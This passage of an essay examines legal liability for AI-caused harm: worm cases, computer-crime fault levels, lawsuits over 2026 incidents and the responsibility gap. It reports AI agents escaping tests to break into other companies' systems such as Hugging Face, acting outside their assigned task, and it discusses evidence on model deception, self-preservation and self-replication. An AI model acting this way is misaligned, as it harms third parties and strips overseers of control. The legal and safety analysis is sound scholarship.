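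An event can involve both misuse and loss of control. Shah and colleagues expect many real cases to be mixtures. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and they advise using the remedies for both misuse and misalignment. The definition of stolen weights in the EU's Code similarly covers removal by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so a company has to guard against both.

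The case for allowing both labels is therefore stronger. If the authorities treat the employee's worm only as misuse, they may arrest the employee and leave the worm running. If they treat it only as loss of control, they may clean up the machines and never look for the person who released it. They need to find out both whether somebody meant harm and whether anyone can still stop the worm, since one answer doesn't determine the other.

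### How strong the evidence is

Whether AI systems could escape human control without anyone wanting them to is partly an empirical question. The October review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such an escape, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

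They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This rating grades the evidence rather than the probability, and they warn against reading it as "unlikely". Strategic deception had the broadest support. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it pointed in opposite directions. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because it is hard to tell self-knowledge from memorised text. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world. That may never change for the most dangerous properties, since researchers can't responsibly release a system to test whether they can regain control of it.

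The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so parts of it are out of date. For example, Air and colleagues' tests of newer models give stronger evidence that models can replicate when told to. The break-ins of 2026 partly address the complaint about artificial settings, because the agents entered real companies' systems. However, the break-ins began in tests, and people regained control.

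Uuk and colleagues define loss of control broadly, as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. But they assess evidence only about systems that seek power without any person intending it, for example by acquiring resources or resisting interference because this would help with almost any goal. Their review doesn't cover deliberate release, which requires much less of the model. Because the person who releases it supplies the motive, the model only has to copy itself faster than defenders can remove it, and doesn't need to deceive its developer or have survival as a goal.

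## Who is responsible for the harm

Someone who deliberately releases a worm that nobody can call back is plainly responsible for the damage it does. Most cases are harder because people did not want some of the damage. However, a person can be responsible for harm that something else caused, even if they did not want it. If a dog bites a visitor against its owner's wishes, the owner may still have to pay the doctor.

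### The Morris case

According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Tappan Morris meant his 1988 worm to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without crashing computers or using much of their time. When he saw how fast it was copying itself, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and his sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

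On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the break-in. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. The judges had to decide whether "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. They compared the wording with the 1984 law it replaced, in which Congress had written "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress wrote "intentionally" only before the access. It wanted to protect people who get into someone else's files by mistake, which Morris had not done. The judges conceded that some remarks in the congressional record supported his reading, but they upheld the conviction.

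Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court pointed out that his worm guessed passwords and that he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account. Although he never chose the individual machines it entered, the court in effect treated each entry as his own act because he had built the worm to make such entries.

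Kerr notes in the *NYU Law Review* that in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), another appeals court refused to require intent to cause damage. Sablan, a former bank employee, had used an old password to get into the bank's computer.

### Three levels of fault

Congress has since rewritten the provision that Morris broke. The current U.S. Code sets out three levels of fault, and the table shows how they apply to the dismissed employee's worm.

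| Level | What the prosecutor must prove | The company's files | The hospital's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional damage | The person knowingly transmitted a program and, as a result, intentionally caused damage without authorization | Yes | Probably not, since the employee had no wish to harm the hospital |
| Reckless damage | The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly caused damage | Yes | Yes, if the employee knew the worm might well spread further and released it anyway |
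| Other damage | The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and, as a result, caused damage and loss | Yes | Probably |

For a first offence that does serious harm, the maximum sentence is generally ten years at the highest level, five years for recklessness, and one year at the lowest level.

The entries for the hospital depend on the wording of the two lower levels, which does not explicitly require the damaged computer to be the one the person broke into. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, jurors likewise decide whether the defendant intentionally accessed a computer and whether this access led to the damage. A prosecutor could therefore rely on the break-in at the company and the erased files at the hospital. The employee did not know about the link between the two, but someone who looked after the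 company's computers would have known that such networks often have outside connections, which makes recklessness a plausible charge.

At the lowest level, the model's contribution hardly matters. If the employee asked only for a script to erase one machine and the model added code for copying it, the employee still broke in on purpose, and damage still resulted. At the higher levels, the added code could help the defence, because an employee who did not know about it is less likely to have intended or disregarded its effects.

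The law is harder to apply if the employee decides not to release the worm and the agent runs it as a test. The employee has then neither knowingly transmitted the program nor intentionally accessed anything, so none of the three levels clearly applies.

### Making and supplying malicious programs

That employee can be liable at an earlier stage under British law. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or obtain a program intending that someone will use it for a computer crime. An employee who obtains a worm from a model while planning to use it commits the offence, whatever happens afterwards.

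Section 3 of the Act deals with the damage itself. It covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. The intention need not relate to any particular computer, so an employee who set out to erase the company's files would struggle to argue that the hospital's computers were not the intended target.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires countries to outlaw producing or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person intends them to be used that way. The article exempts authorised security testing, and countries may opt out of much of it. A general-purpose language model falls outside this definition because its developer designed it for many other uses. Someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards and sells the model as a hacking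 assistant could be covered.

The British offence also covers anyone who supplies a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer crime. Developers know that some customers will try to write malware, but it is unclear whether that makes misuse of a model "likely", since nearly all its users have other purposes. If it did, the offence would also cover the makers of many ordinary programming tools, which is a good reason for courts to read it narrowly.

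Legislators wrote these offences for people who make programs themselves, so a defendant might argue that the model made the program. A Japanese case suggests that this defence is unlikely to succeed. The Japan Times (2024) reported in May that Tokyo police had arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, on suspicion of creating malware by combining designs obtained from generative AI tools. Hayashi admitted it and said he had thought he "could do anything" with AI. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* adds that the work took him under six hours.

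That October, the Tokyo District Court found Hayashi guilty of creating a computer virus. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that he was sentenced to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for a four-year sentence. The offence was making the malware, so nobody had to show that it had caused damage. According to Protos, the judge called his motives "selfish".

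The case gives the tool view only limited support, because Hayashi assembled the program from pieces and so made part of it himself. The court did not have to decide whether someone who types a single sentence and receives a finished worm has made it. The British wording avoids that question, because anyone who asks for a worm and gets one has obtained it, regardless of who made it.

### Companies whose agents broke in

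In the break-ins of 2026, the people running the agents had asked them to hack, but not to hack the businesses they broke into. This makes prosecution difficult at any of the three US levels, since each requires either intentional access or intentional damage. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

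Others think recklessness could be enough. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, an August alert for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company may be reckless if it gives a highly capable model hacking tasks, disables its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. They note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, and cite the Morris case as guidance.

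The Morris case seems a poor precedent for this argument. The statute lets recklessness replace intent only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The Second Circuit noted that Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, which is close to how the AI companies describe what happened. Morris built his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff gave their agents practice targets. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case that let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that did unintended damage, but Porsche had chosen to send that update to its customers' cars.

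Officials have not been eager to prosecute. A June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But in September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after those who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would exclude companies whose agents broke into someone else's systems during a test.

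Civil suits have moved faster. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The strongest evidence of willful blindness is that OpenAI restarted the test in July even though agents had already got out of it. But a person can know that agents may reach the internet without knowing that they will break into a particular company.

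The suit is also weak because the agents did nothing to LASST. To show an injury of its own, the group says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief people about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. LASST wants a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

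State governments do not have the same difficulty. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California sued on November 16 under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices, accusing the company of failing to stop its agents and of deceiving the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details from investigators (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

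Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes cyberattacks in which models "acted without human intervention". The plaintiffs evidently see this independence as a reason to act against the companies that built the models.

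### Negligence, defects and AB 316

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take some care towards them and failed to take it, and that this caused the injury. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone wanted the harm. According to a California Legislature (2025) analysis, California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

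Suppose the hospital in the employee's case sues everyone involved. Its claim against the employee is strong, but a dismissed employee probably can't pay. The employer left a machine open to someone it had just dismissed, and perhaps failed to secure the link between the networks. Either failure could count as negligence.

The claim against the model's developer is harder to prove. The developer would say that the employee's crime was the real cause. The hospital could answer that the crime was foreseeable, because safeguards against malware exist to stop such crimes. The hospital would still have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, but the employee might have used an open-weight model instead.

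Foreseeability is also likely to be the main issue when an agent attacks without being asked. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Developers' own warnings may help persuade jurors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A company that has written this can hardly tell a court that such an action was unimaginable, though it can still argue that it took reasonable precautions.

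Reasonable precautions may not protect the victims. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker a comparison with a tiger whose owner failed to lock the cage. Under the traditional rule, someone who keeps a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked, because the owner chose to keep something dangerous. A similar rule for agents would compensate victims without a dispute over how good the precautions were, but it would also burden people whose agents pose little danger.

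Product liability offers a middle course, since the victim has to prove a defect but not necessarily carelessness. One woman has already sued OpenAI over a stalker who used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists claims for negligence, design defect and failure to warn. What counts as a defect in a language model is less clear. If a user asks for a simple script and the model adds self-copying code, the model looks defective, like a chainsaw with a faulty brake. But a user who asks for a worm and gets one has received what they wanted, so the victim must argue that a properly designed model would have refused.

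A new European Union directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it might help a patient injured by the worm but not the hospital that lost its files. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some publishers of open-weight models.

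In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, as AB 316. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

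The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law doesn't make anyone liable, and it leaves defendants free to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A developer sued over the employee's worm could not argue that the model acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage or that the employee was mostly to blame.

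LASST relies on AB 316 in its suit. The law would stop OpenAI from defending itself by blaming its agents, but LASST would still have to prove what people at OpenAI knew, because California's hacking statute requires knowledge. AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, which may be a problem for LASST, because nobody accessed its computers.

Under AB 316, defendants cannot avoid liability merely by showing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This rule has a purpose only if AI systems can cause harm autonomously in some sense, and the law does not define models as tools.

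### The responsibility gap

A defendant who may not blame the machine might still deserve no blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines that learn would produce harm for which nobody could fairly answer. The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
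2. The makers and users of a machine that learns from experience cannot, in principle, fully predict or control its behaviour.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or find a way to deal with the gap, since traditional ways of assigning responsibility would not close it.

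Matthias was writing about machines that keep changing after they leave the factory. The second premise applies nearly as well to a released language model. Its weights stay fixed, but when it runs as an agent, its behaviour can change a great deal as its prompt grows over many hours.

Most replies dispute the first premise. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day can't predict or control where the sparks will land, but knows enough to be responsible if they burn down a barn. Responsibility depends on whether the person knew, or should have known, that the outcome was uncertain and potentially serious. People who deploy an unpredictable system know that it is unpredictable, so they accept the risk. Morris was convicted even though he could not predict how often his worm would copy itself.

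This reply works well for OpenAI, which had seen its agents escape once before, but less well when everyone took sensible precautions and something very unlikely happened anyway. We may then make somebody pay compensation, but it is hard to say that anyone did wrong. The philosopher John Danaher called a related problem the "retribution gap" in 2016. After a serious injury, people want to see someone who deserves it punished, and an insurance payout does not satisfy them.

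The gap in compensation is therefore easier to close than the gap in blame. A legislature can make an agent's operator pay for the harm it does, just as the tiger's owner pays, but it cannot put the operator to blame by passing a law. Gaps in blame existed before AI, since nobody may be to blame when a bridge collapses in an earthquake stronger than any on record. The worry about AI is that people will claim nobody is to blame when someone was careless, and the incidents of 2026 give little support to such a claim.

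Much of the law depends on what a person intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI systems have no intentions, so companies could escape some liability under such laws by having software do what an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts judge an AI system's behaviour by objective standards, such as whether it was reasonable, or treat the system as though it intended the foreseeable results of what it did. The people and companies that design and deploy the system would then be responsible. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce the duty of care owed to others.

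Their principle clearly covers the two departments whose agents fought over the company's records. If two clerks had sabotaged each other's work while doing their jobs, and a hospital had been harmed, the company would usually have to pay for what its employees did. Under the principle, it should not pay less because software agents did the sabotage instead.

The comparison with an employee sets a minimum standard of care, which may be too low. An agent can take thousands of actions in the time a clerk takes a few, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a company that watches its agents only as closely as its clerks may expose strangers to far more danger. The comparison also fits civil cases better than criminal ones. A court can reasonably order a company to pay because its agent failed to act as a careful person would have, but sending an engineer to prison on that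 basis would be harder to justify. This may be why the suits over Hugging Face have moved ahead of any prosecution.

### Duties written for a model

Developers also write documents meant to guide how their models behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution distinguishes instructed behaviour, which a user or business customer explicitly requested, from uninstructed behaviour, which results from Claude's own judgement. It holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard. It also treats harm that Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that Claude facilitates, which happens through somebody else's free choice.

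The two distinctions together give four kinds of case:

| | Facilitated harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | A model writes the worm that the employee asks for and releases | An agent erases the company's files on the employee's orders |
| Uninstructed | A model adds copying code to a simple script, and the employee runs it | An agent given harmless work breaks into a stranger's server |

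The constitution uses human cases to compare degrees of responsibility. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments without being asked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later commits a burglary.

By this standard, writing the employee's worm is the least serious of the four, but it is still unacceptable. The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, including harmful cyber operations that could cause substantial damage. It also says that someone who lies to Claude to get its help, as the espionage group did when it posed as a security firm, takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result.

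The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec distinguish harmful instructions from misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective, and from execution errors, where it understands the task but makes a mistake. The last two correspond roughly to uninstructed harm. The Model Spec forbids models from facilitating the gravest harms, including the creation of cyber weapons, and separately forbids them from taking illegal actions themselves. Under the Model Spec, an agent should also stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face while writing that the attack was outside their task clearly broke this rule.

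These documents give a model duties, which nobody does for an ordinary tool, so they may seem to concede that a model is more than a tool. The constitution explains how Claude should act by comparing it to the adviser and the locksmith, who are people and can deserve blame. Its rules also can't be applied mechanically, because a model has to work out who is likely to be asking and whether anyone authorised the next step.

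A defender of the tool view can reply that the documents are design specifications that happen to be in English, because developers can train a language model on text. Guide dogs are a useful comparison, because trainers teach them to disobey an order to step in front of a car, which requires the dog to judge the traffic for itself. If the dog gets it wrong, people may ask whether the trainer prepared it badly, but they don't hold the dog legally responsible.

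The comparison seems right about blame. A model that follows such rules takes account of purposes and risks when it chooses what to do, and in that sense it is more than a tool. But that doesn't mean the model can be held responsible for the result. It has no money to compensate a hospital, and retraining would not punish it.

Companies gain little legally from the idea that a model has its own duties. An employer often has to pay for what an employee does on the job even if the staff handbook forbade it, and Ayres and Balkin's principle would treat AI agents the same way. Published rules may even help the victim's case. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published rules against unrequested harm before their agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so neither can easily argue that it didn't foresee the possibility.
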